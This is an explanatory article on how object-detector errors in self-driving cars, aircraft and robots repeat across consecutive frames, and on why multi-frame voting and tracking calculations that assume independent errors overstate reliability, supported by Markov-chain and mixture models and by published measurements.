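# Temporal correlation of perception errors and the limits of multi-frame voting

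## Detectors, frames and the assumption of independent errors

Temporal correlation of perception errors is the tendency of an automated object detector to repeat a mistake from one camera image or lidar scan (a laser distance measurement) to the next. It matters for self-driving cars, aircraft that use cameras to find runways or other traffic, and robots that work near people. Their engineers seldom rely on a single image of an object. They combine many, and the benefit depends on how often the errors in those images coincide. The simplest assumption, which published safety calculations make, is that errors coincide only by chance.

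### What a detector puts out for one frame

A frame is one camera image or lidar scan together with the detector's output for it. The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values that developers fit to labeled example images. Given a new image, it returns a list of boxes. *Reliable Multi-Object Tracking in the Presence of Unreliable Detections* (2021) describes each box with five numbers: two for its position, one each for width and height, and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the box holds an object of the wanted class. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), the most widely deployed real-time detectors in industry belong to the YOLO family. They are fast because they compute boxes and class probabilities in a single pass through the network. *YOLO26* (2025), a review of the family, traces this design to work by Joseph Redmon and colleagues in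 2016.

Engineers set a confidence threshold and discard the detector's boxes that fall below it. Raising the threshold removes more spurious boxes but also loses more real objects, as Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, about a camera-based landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. The confidence looks like a probability but may not behave like one. If it did, about 30% of all detections with a confidence of 70% would be wrong. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint study by Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, that failing this test is a known problem of modern networks. Multiplying confidences over several frames is therefore not a reliable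 way to calculate the chance of an error.

A miss, or false negative, is a frame in which the detector fails to detect an object that is present. A false detection, or false positive, is a detection that corresponds to no real object. The per-frame miss rate, p, is the share of frames containing an object in which the detector misses it. What counts as a hit is partly a choice. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a NASA study of an airport sign detector, requires both a correct box and a correct class label and counts everything else as a miss.

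Misses are hard to notice in operation because a missed pedestrian leaves no trace in the output. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor for such failures. Without it, their detector found 64.3% of the people in images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. COCO contains many small and half-hidden figures, so this result doesn't predict how often a detector would find a pedestrian directly ahead of a car, but it shows that p can be far from zero.

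Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) lists among the conventional scores for a single detector. It summarizes how many detections are correct and how many objects the detector finds, across all confidence thresholds. Shuffling the frames of a test video would not change the mAP, so the score does not measure whether misses come singly or in long runs.

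### From many frames to one decision

An encounter is the whole period in which the system must perceive one object, such as the approach to a runway or the seconds a pedestrian takes to cross the road. It usually contains many frames. Daedalean's camera takes six images a second, so five minutes with the runway in view produce 1,800 frames.

A tracker links detections over time and keeps an estimate of each object. It predicts where an object should appear next, attaches any detection that lands close to the prediction, and keeps tracking the object for a while if none does. The rules for starting and ending a track can be very simple. *SWTrack* (2024) starts a track after two observations and deletes it after four frames without a detection. The runway tracker that Balduzzi and colleagues describe similarly requires a minimum number of detections before it displays a track and drops the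 track after a maximum number of missed frames. This tracker is conventional software, and the network beneath it works on single images only. Cima and colleagues defend this division as good practice because it keeps the part that is hardest to guarantee as small as possible and handles time with methods that engineers know how to analyze.

Multi-frame voting accepts an object or a class only if at least K of the last N frames support it. In Pai's example, an aircraft taxis toward a No Entry sign, and the software confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, in any order. The same kind of rule can filter out false detections. *Detecting and Tracking Small and Dense Moving Objects in Satellite Videos* (2021) keeps a candidate object only if it recurs often enough over a run of successive frames. A low K reduces misses but lets more false detections through, and a high K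 does the opposite.

Trackers and votes repair isolated errors well. One missed frame among eleven good ones does not change the result. They fail when an error run, meaning an unbroken series of wrong frames for one object, lasts so long that the vote has only wrong frames to count and the tracker reaches the limit of its extrapolation.

### Ten frames and one in ten billion

Independence is the assumption that an error in one frame does not change the probability of an error in another. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames and its errors are independent, the chance of missing it in two given frames is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance of missing it in all of ten frames is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. At six frames a second, ten frames take less than two seconds. A mediocre detector therefore appears to quickly reach a reliability that few test programs could confirm directly,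 and to improve it by another factor of ten with each further frame, without new hardware or retraining.

Balduzzi and colleagues used the same reasoning for their tracker. With a 10% miss rate and a five-minute track, they estimated about a 1.6% chance of losing the runway at some point if the tracker drops the track after five consecutive missed frames. Raising the limit to ten frames adds less than a second of extrapolation and reduces that chance by a factor of 100,000, to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The team assumed independence "for simplicity" and wrote that a complete assessment would add the correlations.

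Their treatment of false detections depends heavily on the assumption of independent errors. Random spurious boxes would have to line up along a plausible path for several consecutive frames before the tracker identified them as a runway, which is very unlikely. But a real object that resembles a runway, such as a stretch of road, can cause false detections in frame after frame. The false detections in Daedalean's flight tests were of this persistent kind, and requiring several consecutive detections offers little protection against them.

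The chance of ten misses always equals the chance of a miss in frame 1, times the chance of a miss in frame 2 given the miss in frame 1, times the chance of a miss in frame 3 given the misses in frames 1 and 2, and so on. The ten-frame figure assumes independence only when it replaces each of the nine conditional chances with the unconditional 10%. If each were 90% instead, the product would be 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 4%.

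### Identically distributed but not independent

Statisticians often assume that observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Frames are identically distributed if each, taken alone, has the same probability of an error. That condition is much easier to meet than independence, which concerns how errors in different frames are related.

Suppose an airport has ten signs, nine clean and one faded. An aircraft approaches one sign, chosen at random, and takes ten images of it. The detector finds the clean signs in every image and the faded sign in none. Before the approach begins, the probability of a miss is 10% for each image, so the errors are identically distributed. They are not independent, because a miss in the first image means that the sign is the faded one and that the detector will miss it in the other nine images too. The probability of missing the sign in all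 ten images is therefore 10%, the same as for a single image.

A less extreme detector might miss the clean signs in 5% of images and the faded sign in 55%, which again averages 10%. Suppose also that for any one sign the misses fall at random. The frames are then conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent only for a given state of some shared condition, such as the object's surface or the weather. If an engineer does not know which sign lies ahead, a miss makes the faded sign more likely and so raises the probability of another miss from 10% to 32.5%. The chance of ten misses is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from the faded sign.

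| Detector | Per-frame miss rate | Chance of a miss right after a miss | Chance of ten misses in ten frames | Correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every sign equally hard, frames independent | 10% | 10% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Faded sign harder, frames conditionally independent | 10% | 32.5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.25 |
| Faded sign always missed, clean signs never | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1 |

The last column gives the within-encounter correlation, ρ, which measures how strongly errors in two frames of the same encounter are linked, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all frames are right or wrong together). For misses, ρ = (P₂ − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where P₂ is the probability that both frames are misses. In the middle row that is (0.0325 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.25. The per-frame miss rate alone does not distinguish the three detectors, although their chances of missing a sign completely differ by a factor of up to a billion.

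Reliability testing also uses conditional independence, where the shared condition can be the system's unknown failure probability. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) rely on theorems that treat successive trials as i.i.d. given that probability. They report a belief among researchers that dependence between successive trials hardly matters when failures are absent or very rare, but add that this needs further study. Even if the belief is right, it offers little support for treating raw frames as independent, because a detector that misses one frame in ten does not fail rarely.

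### Where the probability comes from

Describing detection errors in terms of chance fits poorly with how a trained network works. Pai explains that a network that no longer learns is a fixed function, so the same image always produces the same output. The sign detector in that study also has no memory, so its output for one image does not depend on the images before it.

The probability lies in the inputs. Pai defines the error probability of a network f as a sum over all possible images x:

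Pr(error) = Σₓ 1[f(x) is wrong] × Pr(x)

The bracketed term is 1 for an image the network gets wrong and 0 for an image it gets right, and Pr(x) is how often the image occurs in operation. A miss rate of 10% thus means that this network will fail on 10% of the images the camera takes of the object. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula and interpret it as the long-run share of failures over independently selected inputs.

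Consecutive camera frames are not independent samples. A sixth of a second after one picture of a sign, the camera captures another of the same sign, with the same paint in the same light, slightly larger. If a deterministic network processed one stored image ten times, it would give ten identical answers, and a vote among them would carry no more weight than a single frame. Ten images drawn at random from all the world's airports would be close to independent. Ten consecutive frames fall somewhere between these extremes, and knowing that the network is deterministic is not enough to work out where.

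Cima and colleagues consider arguments for both independent and correlated errors. If the network fails on an image because of an isolated flaw, changing a single pixel may correct the error, and the next frame is then no more likely to fail than any other. If the image belongs to a region where training data were thin or the task is intrinsically hard, the next frame probably belongs there too, and the error tends to repeat. The relative frequency of the two cases has to be measured.

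Pai acknowledges that the images, and hence the network's answers, are "identically distributed but not independent", so the i.i.d. condition behind the vote calculation does not hold. Pai nevertheless keeps the assumption for deriving requirements, among them a miss rate of at most 10% per image, and argues that it would become a problem only in verification, which must use real, correlated image sequences. The argument depends heavily on that verification, because the detector that always misses the faded sign meets the 10% requirement exactly and still fails in one encounter out of ten, whatever value of K the designers choose. Only a test against the target for the whole encounter, which Pai also requires, would reveal the problem.

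### Scores per frame, targets per hour

Regulators and safety engineers set their targets per flight or over a period of time, not per frame. Pai adopts a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for failure of the airport sign alert, which counts as minor because the pilots are also watching for the signs. The sign detector's share of the budget is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Balduzzi and colleagues list targets such as the number of false detections per flight hour and the probability of not detecting a visible runway for more than a set number of seconds. The usual unit is the failure rate per hour, which is the expected number of hazardous failures in an hour of operation.

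A per-frame miss rate does not determine how long an object goes undetected at a stretch, because that also depends on how the misses cluster. At six frames a second, an hour holds 21,600 frames. If an object is in view throughout and the miss rate is 10%, the detector misses it in 2,160 of them. Isolated misses would hardly affect a tracker, but if all 2,160 were consecutive, the object would go undetected for six minutes.

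*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in automated driving, makes this conversion an explicit step. The hazard depends on a sequence of errors, while the perception component works on one frame at a time. In one example, a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. Repeated errors in the position of an approaching vehicle lead to a wrong estimate of its speed, and the car turns when it should not. The safety case therefore needs a "linking expression" that uses the probabilities of frame-level error patterns to bound the probability of the sequence, and the expression may change with conditions such as rain. Multiplying per-frame error rates is the simplest linking expression, and is valid only if the errors are independent.

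Some evidence suggests that the clustering of misses matters more for safety than their number. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations in which an automated car followed another vehicle while the experimenters varied its perception errors. Collisions became rarer as the share of time with a detection rose to about 75%, but further increases brought no improvement. The length of the gaps without a detection had a much stronger effect. The 75% figure is specific to that simulator and maneuver and should not be applied to real roads, but one would expect long gaps to matter more in any system that can tolerate short ones.

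## Why a detector's errors repeat from frame to frame

How long an object stays undetected depends on what causes the misses. A detector that works on single images has no memory, so its errors repeat only because neighboring frames share something that makes the object hard to detect. That condition can last a fraction of a second or as long as the network stays in service.

### Causes that last one frame and causes that last for years

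| Cause | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Image noise | One frame | The next exposure |
| Brief occlusion, glare, motion blur | Some frames | Movement of the obstruction, or a steadier camera |
| Distance and viewing angle | Changes over the encounter | Movement of the vehicle or the object |
| The object's color, shape or surface | The whole encounter | The next object |
| Weather, a dirty lens | Many encounters | Better weather, cleaning |
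| A gap in the training data | Every encounter with such an object | Retraining |

Image noise arises because a camera sensor never records exactly the same values twice. In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating, and what can we do* (2022), researchers nearly isolated its effect. They filmed static models under a lamp that did not flicker and took the frames directly from the camera to avoid video compression. The number of objects the detectors reported still fluctuated noticeably.

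A tiny displacement of the image has a similar effect. Detectors shrink an image in several stages, and a small shift changes which pixels they merge. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) placed each test image in four positions at most one pixel apart, then selected the best and worst position for each image. The average precision of three detectors differed by 5.1 to 8.1 points between the best and worst positions. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. Objects in ordinary video aren't always in the worst position, so the typical effect is smaller. As an object moves across the pixel grid, misses caused by its alignment with the grid come and go. If the camera and the object both stand still, the alignment stays the same and these misses can persist.

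Noise matters mainly for objects the detector can barely detect. Suppose noise in the confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the detection threshold is 0.5. A clean sign with an average confidence of 0.9 is eight standard deviations above the threshold, so noise almost never causes a miss. A faded sign with an average of 0.52 falls below the threshold in about a third of frames. Its misses occur at random, but the fading that makes them possible lasts for the whole encounter.

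Some causes of detection errors last for several frames. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) call a brief miss of an object that remains visible "detector flicker" and attribute it to partial occlusion, changes in lighting or size, and motion blur. Their software fills such gaps with predicted boxes. On 200 dashcam clips with five labeled frames a second, filling at most two frames in a row raised average precision from just under 0.58 to 0.617. In pilot tests, windows of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed in the output. These results are consistent with many misses ending within half a second, but they don't measure how long misses last, because a long window also reduces accuracy when an object has really left the view. Blur and occlusion can last longer. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019) analyzes a video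 in which a detector loses objects in many frames at the start because of motion blur and has trouble again at the end because of occlusion.

Distance usually changes more gradually. A distant object covers fewer pixels and returns fewer laser points. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded 20-second street scenes. They grouped objects by how much of each was visible and by position around the car, using rings 10 meters deep and sectors of 30 degrees. Detection rates fell with distance and were generally higher for less occluded objects. An approaching car thus moves from a region where misses are common into one where they are rare.

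An object's material and color don't change during an encounter, but they need not cause a miss in every frame. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) show a distant black car that a lidar detector loses for three frames and then finds again. They think the likely cause is the car's distance combined with its black surface, which absorbs laser light. Since the car was equally black in all the frames, its color can only have made it borderline for the detector.

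Weather and dirt on the lens last longer than a single encounter, so errors on one pedestrian are correlated with errors on the next. A gap in the training data correlates errors across a whole fleet, because every vehicle that runs the same network has the same gap.

### Error states that end

A two-state Markov chain is the simplest model of a temporary cause. It is a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. The two states here are "miss" and "hit", a frame in which the detector finds the object. If a is the probability of a miss right after a miss, and b the probability of a miss right after a hit, then in the long run:

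- per-frame miss rate: p = b / (1 − a + b)
- average length of an error run: 1 / (1 − a) frames
- correlation between frames k apart: (a − b)ᵏ
- chance of n misses in n frames: p × aⁿ⁻¹

If a equals b, the errors are independent. If a is 91% and b is 1%, the miss rate is 10% and the average run of misses lasts about 11 frames, or nearly two seconds at six frames a second. The correlation fades as the gap between frames grows, because the error state eventually ends.

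*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* uses such a chain to generate the misses in its simulations. It sets the long-run share of time in each state and the average time before a change, and varies that average up to ten seconds. Piazzoni and colleagues instead estimated the transition probabilities from data, with a separate chain for each combination of zone and visibility. Their reference labels come only twice a second, so the chains describe persistence over half-second steps and cannot capture a flicker that lasts one camera frame.

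Motro and Ghosh apply the chain to a hidden property they call "detectable". While an object is detectable, the detector finds it with the usual probability, and otherwise never finds it. Noise can therefore cause an isolated miss without starting a long run of errors.

### Objects that are hard throughout

A mixture model assumes that each object has its own miss rate and keeps it for the whole encounter. In the simplest version, a share h of objects is hard, with miss rate q₁, and the rest are easy, with miss rate q₂. Misses occur independently for any one object. Then:

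- per-frame miss rate: p = h q₁ + (1 − h) q₂
- correlation between any two frames: ρ = h (1 − h) (q₁ − q₂)² / (p (1 − p))
- chance of n misses in n frames: h q₁ⁿ + (1 − h) q₂ⁿ

The airport where the detector misses one faded sign in 55% of frames and each of nine clean signs in 5% fits this model. A Markov chain with a = 32.5% and b = 7.5% has the same overall miss rate of 10% and the same correlation of 0.25 between neighboring frames. The two models are indistinguishable from pairs of consecutive frames alone, but they make very different predictions for a longer encounter.

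| Prediction | Markov chain | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a miss after one miss | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| Chance of a miss after three misses in a row | 32.5% | 54.7% |
| Correlation between frames ten apart | about 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| Chance of ten misses in ten frames | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of frames missed in a 1,800-frame encounter | close to 10% for every sign | about 5% for nine signs in ten, 55% for the faded one |

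In the Markov chain, good and bad spells average out over a long encounter. Over 1,800 frames, the share of missed frames has a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points between encounters. In the mixture, the difference between signs remains however long the encounter lasts.

The models are more similar than the table suggests. Motro and Ghosh's chain becomes a mixture if its hidden "detectable" property never changes, and a condition is practically fixed if it lasts much longer than the encounter. For example, an error state that lasts ten minutes on average has less than a 2% chance of ending during a ten-second encounter.

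Economists face a similar problem when they follow people over several years. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* distinguishes "true state dependence", in which an earlier outcome itself affects the next one, from "spurious" state dependence, which appears because some people are more prone to the outcome in every period. A detector without memory cannot show true state dependence, so a Markov chain model of its errors only summarizes the effects of conditions that come and go. The complete vehicle can show it, because if a miss keeps the vehicle from braking, its next image shows the obstacle from closer up than it otherwise would.

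The order of the errors helps distinguish the models. In the mixture, every order of the same hits and misses is equally likely, so three misses in the first three of ten frames are as probable as misses in frames 1, 4 and 8. In the Markov chain above, the clustered sequence is about 35 times as likely as the scattered one. A test can therefore reject the mixture if misses cluster too much. But rejecting the mixture does not show which other model is right, as *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) explains for models of repeated choices. State dependence, serial correlation and individuals whose type changes over time all remain possible. For a detector, a steady fall in the miss rate as an object comes closer would be enough to reject the mixture, even without an error state that switches on and off.

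### Rain and reflective surfaces

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues illustrate the difference between independent and dependent errors with an automated car that is waiting to turn left and repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. If precipitation causes the errors, they treat them as independent, provided that the calculation covers only driving in precipitation. This is plausible because different drops lie between the sensor and the oncoming car in each frame. If the errors come from how the oncoming car's surface reflects light, they are not independent, because the surface is the same in every frame.

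Suppose a detector misses cars in 30% of frames, both in rain and when the cars have reflective surfaces. If the misses in rain are independent from frame to frame, the chance of ten in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. With reflective cars, the detector might always miss three cars in ten and never miss the other seven. The chance that it misses a randomly chosen reflective car ten times in a row is then 30%.

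Narrowing the condition would make the errors independent even for the reflective cars. For the three that the detector always misses, a miss in one frame gives no new information about the next, so the errors are technically conditionally independent. The encounter is no safer, because the per-frame miss rate for these cars is 100%, and so is the probability of missing them in every frame. But calculating the miss rate separately for these cars lets an engineer see the danger, which an average over all reflective cars would hide.

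Rain may be too broad a condition for errors within it to be independent. If a detector misses 10% of frames in drizzle and 50% in a downpour, and the two are equally common, the average is again 30%. But the chance of ten misses in a row is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, some 80 times the figure for uniform rain. A drop on the sensor's window can also stay there for many frames. *The missing link* gives no measurements for either of its examples, so it is plausible that errors in rain are independent, but someone would need to test this at each intensity.

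At the end of the same paper, Salay and colleagues say that assuming independence is appropriate for "typical" cars, but that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably miss it in all later frames. They therefore propose separate linking expressions for typical and atypical cars, although their own worked example assumes independence for all cars. To use separate expressions, engineers would need to know which cars are atypical for the detector and how common they are. This is hardest for the kinds of car that nobody thought to include in the training data.

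### Blinking lamps, distant cars and phantom vehicles

Many LED lamps pulse too fast for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can catch a lamp lit in one frame and dark in the next. For example, a lamp that pulses 105 times a second goes through three and a half cycles between two frames of a camera that takes 30 images a second. A detector might then miss a traffic light in every second frame. Each run of errors lasts only one frame, although the flicker lasts for the whole encounter. Errors in neighboring frames have a correlation of −1, outside the usual range of 0 to 1 for ρ, while errors two frames apart have a correlation of 1. A Markov chain with a = 0 and b = 100% reproduces this pattern, but a mixture cannot, because its correlation is never negative.

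A detector can also miss one object in one frame and a different object in the next. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, show two images taken 0.03 seconds apart. The detector Mask R-CNN finds a man but misses a woman in the first image, then finds the woman but misses the man in the second, so it finds three of four people both times. The team defines consistency as the share of objects that a detector either finds in both of two successive frames or misses in both. Across several detectors and videos, consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%. These figures are hard to interpret without the miss rates, because a detector with a 10% miss rate and independent errors would have a consistency of 82%.

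A Markov chain and a mixture model both give wrong predictions when the detector finds a car only once it is near. Suppose each approaching car is in view for 60 frames, and the detector misses it in the first 30 and finds it in the last 30. In a Markov chain fitted to these frames, a, the chance that a miss is followed by another miss, would be 29/30, or about 97%. The model would predict that the detector never finds about 14% of approaching cars, although it finds every one at the same distance. A mixture model errs in the other direction. The detector misses every car in exactly half the frames, so no car appears harder to detect than another, and the model treats the frames as independent. It would put the chance of 30 misses in a row at about one in a billion, although this happens with every car.

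The correlation for these cars also depends on which frames one compares, falling from about 0.97 for neighboring frames to close to zero for two frames drawn at random from the encounter. A value of ρ is therefore meaningful only if it is reported with the spacing of the frames. A better model for this case makes the miss rate depend on distance, as the zones of Piazzoni and colleagues do. Safety then depends on whether the car can still stop from the distance at which the detector first finds the obstacle.

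The word "encounter" fits false detections poorly because there is no real object to encounter, but one can instead follow the place where the false box appears. Motro and Ghosh describe a lidar detector that reports a vehicle beside the road where there is probably only a combination of a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles. The box persists over several frames and disappears when the sensor views the scene from a different angle. They build their tracker on the assumption that false detections are unlikely to move or to survive a change of viewpoint.

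If the poles stay in place, the next car with the same detector will probably report the same false vehicle there, as we would expect from a mixture of easy and hard places, even though the error looks like a state that ends by itself during a single drive. How long the error lasts also depends on the car's speed. A car that drives past at 10 meters a second may leave the misleading viewpoint within a second, while one that stops there for a red light could report the phantom vehicle until the light changes. Engineers who measure error runs in moving traffic may therefore greatly underestimate how long they last for a stationary car.

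## Measurements of errors across consecutive frames

There is little direct evidence on how long detection errors last. Researchers have published results of voting over short image sequences, delays before a first detection, agreement rates between neighboring frames, and a few striking cases from recorded driving. Nobody seems to have published the most useful measurement, the correlation between misses as a function of the time between them, for a current detector on ordinary roads. Still, the existing results fairly clearly contradict the assumption that errors are independent across frames.

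### Votes over ten images of a traffic sign

*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, by Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), reports the most informative experiment on voting. They used 1,307 image series from a public German traffic sign collection. Each series follows a car's approach to one sign in 29 or 30 images. Every image contains a sign for the network to name, so an error is a wrong name, not a missed sign. They trained the network on 522 series and tested it on ten-image runs cut from random starting points in 392 others. After each image, a majority vote chose the name that the network had given most often so far in the run, and the newest image settled ties.

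The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. The vote was wrong in an average of 5.57% of cases over the ten steps, and in 3.69% at the tenth image.

The vote would have failed far less often if the errors had been independent. With ten images, it can fail only if the network gets five or more wrong, because six correct names always win. At an error rate of 7.89% per image, the chance of five or more independent errors is about 0.055%. The measured failure rate of 3.69% is 67 times as high.

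The network errs less as the sign comes nearer and fills more pixels, but this change in error rate across the ten images does not explain the gap. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1956 that, for independent errors with a fixed average rate, a count this far above the average is most likely when every image has the same rate. A falling error rate therefore cannot push the figure for independent errors above 0.055%. It does make the vote look more useful than it is. The tenth image is easier than the average image, so using it alone would have produced part of the fall from 7.89% to 3.69%.

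The 5.57% average is harder to interpret. Independent errors at a constant rate would give about 2.0%, but correlation may not explain the whole difference, because the first two votes are no better than single images and the early images are the hardest.

A simple mixture of easy and hard series can reproduce the result at the tenth image. If the network gives the same wrong name throughout 3.7% of the series and errs at random in 4.4% of the images in the rest, the single-image error is 7.9%, the vote at the tenth image fails in 3.7% of series, and ρ is about 0.45. Other mixtures would fit equally well, and this one probably divides the series too sharply. Under it, voting would stop helping after about five images, but Groß and colleagues did not see the improvement level off after ten. Some of the continued improvement may be due to the approach to the sign.

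An important weakness of the experiment is that its method of adding image defects creates part of the correlation that then makes voting less effective. The original recordings include no information about weather or the state of the lens, so the team added defects with software: rain, darkness, haze, two kinds of backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt or condensation on the lens, and motion blur. They drew realistic combinations from German weather records and street maps, and gave each series one combination. Only motion blur and artificial backlight could change within a series.

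The choice is reasonable for dirt on a lens, which stays in place while a car passes a sign, but real raindrops move, and glare comes and goes as the road bends. The result also depends on only 392 recorded approaches to signs, because the team made 28 versions of each to produce the 329,280 test images. Running the same vote on the unaltered photographs would show how much of the correlation comes from the signs themselves.

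### Product, minimum and maximum

Groß and colleagues also asked how a vehicle should calculate its uncertainty after several images, meaning the probability that the voted name is wrong. For each single image, a decision tree estimates that probability from conditions such as rain and darkness. The team compared three simple rules for combining the estimates:

- The product rule multiplies them, as if errors were independent.
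- The minimum rule keeps the lowest estimate in the series.
- The maximum rule keeps the highest.

For three images with uncertainties of 5%, 10% and 20%, the rules give 0.1%, 5% and 20%.

The team's own method uses a second decision tree that learns from complete series how often the vote is wrong, without assuming any particular relationship between errors. Its inputs include the share of images that agree with the vote, the number of images so far, the number of different names the network has given, and the accumulated certainty of the images that agree. The share and the accumulated certainty were enough for the best result.

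| Estimate of the vote's uncertainty | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Newest image only | 0.000039 | 0.0498 |
| Product | 0.0056 | 0.0490 |
| Minimum | 0.00018 | 0.0481 |
| Maximum | 0.0000005 | 0.0588 |
| Groß and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 0.0356 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and the outcome, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from stating too low a probability. The product rule's overconfidence is 0.0056. Because this is an average of squares, we take its square root to get the typical shortfall, which is about 7.5 percentage points and exceeds the vote's average error rate of 5.57%.

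The product is far too low mainly because the errors are correlated. Groß and colleagues explain that "constant or slowly changing environment factors lead to systematic mistakes". If haze caused the error in the first image, it is still there in the second, so multiplying by another 10% wrongly treats the two errors as independent.

The product has a second flaw, which would remain even if errors were independent. It gives the chance that every image is wrong, but a majority vote can fail when only half of them are. For ten images at 7.89%, the product is about 10⁻¹¹, while a vote with independent errors would fail in about 0.03% of series. This difference hardly matters at the tenth image, because both figures are negligible next to the measured 3.69%. It matters more after three images, when the product is 0.05% and a vote with independent errors would fail in 1.8% of series.

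The minimum rule works if no single estimate is too low, but in practice some are, and the rule selects those. The maximum rule is the safest of the three, but a new image can only raise its estimate or leave it unchanged, so more images never increase the vehicle's confidence. The maximum rule also has a worse Brier score than the product rule, so an engineer who compared only Brier scores would choose the dangerous product rule over the safer maximum rule.

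Groß and colleagues' own method assigned an uncertainty of just 0.72% to about two thirds of cases, at a confidence level of 99.9%. This is a good reason to learn the effect of correlation from data. However, the result holds for series like those in the calibration set, which received the same kinds of artificial defect as the test set. The uncertainty estimates could again be too low if a vehicle meets defects that last longer than those in the calibration series.

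### Objects that stay undetected for a hundred frames

Ten images are too few to show how long an error can last. Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, followed objects for much longer. They selected 120 clips, labeled in every frame, from ImageNet VID, a collection of animal and vehicle videos. For each of 666 objects, they counted the frames between its first appearance and its first detection, which is the length of the initial run of errors.

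If a detector had the same probability of finding every object in every frame, independently of other frames, these delays would follow a geometric distribution. Mao and colleagues estimated that probability from the average delay and calculated how many objects should still be undetected after 100 frames, which is more than three seconds at 30 frames a second.

| Detector | Average delay in frames | Expected share undetected after 100 frames | Measured share |
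|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.8 | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| R-FCN | 33.5 | 5.3% | 10.2% |
| R-FCN with Deep Feature Flow | 43.3 | 10.2% | 14.3% |

All three detectors left more objects undetected than expected if errors were independent across frames, and Faster R-CNN left nine times the expected number. This comparison understates the excess, because objects with very long delays raise the average from which the team calculated the expected share. Using the team's averages with long delays cut off, the expected shares fall to about 0.09%, 1.8% and 4.4%.

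Mao and colleagues attribute the excess delay to "hard instances". Their examples of the objects with the longest delays include some at very low resolution and others mostly hidden by an obstacle or the edge of the image. Small objects generally had longer delays too. One version of Faster R-CNN had an average delay of 13.5 frames for small objects and 6.2 for large ones, averaged over several false detection rates.

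The average delays are hard to reconcile with independence. If errors were independent across frames, a delay of 33.5 frames would mean that R-FCN detects an object in only about 3% of frames. A detector that poor would almost certainly not reach R-FCN's mAP of 0.64, even though mAP also credits boxes with low confidence. R-FCN presumably detects most objects far more often once they have fully entered the picture. It would then miss objects unusually often when they first appear, which matters for a car pulling out of a driveway, but the delay is weaker evidence about errors in the middle of a long approach.

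The experiment also covered detectors that combine information from several frames inside the network. One of these, flow-guided feature aggregation, improved R-FCN's mAP from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the average delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because its confidence in a new object built up slowly. In such a detector, information from earlier frames can prolong an error even after the conditions that caused it have changed. Adding memory to remove flicker may therefore lengthen error runs at the start of an encounter.

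Mean average precision (mAP), the usual accuracy score, barely changes when objects are detected later. When Mao and colleagues deleted the first five detections of every object, the average delay rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames, while mAP fell from 0.64 to 0.63.

### Consistency between neighboring frames

Tung and colleagues obtained their consistency scores of 83.2% to 97.1% by running four detectors on videos from the MOT Challenge, a public test for trackers. Each person in these videos has an identity label, so researchers can check whether a detector misses the same person twice. The more accurate detectors were also more consistent.

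Consistency, C, depends on both the miss rate and the correlation between neighboring frames:

C = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

The average length of an error run is 2p / (1 − C) frames, if one ignores runs that begin or end because the object enters or leaves the picture. The table applies these formulas to the two ends of the measured range for three assumed miss rates.

| Assumed miss rate | C = 83.2%: correlation | C = 83.2%: average error run | C = 97.1%: correlation | C = 97.1%: average error run |
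|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 | 1.2 frames | 0.84 | 7 frames |
| 30% | 0.60 | 3.6 frames | 0.93 | 21 frames |
| 50% | 0.66 | 6 frames | 0.94 | 34 frames |

The same consistency could come from almost independent errors or from strongly correlated ones. The higher miss rates seem more realistic, since the videos show crowds and the team counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.7. If so, the correlation between frames a thirtieth of a second apart was probably above 0.6.

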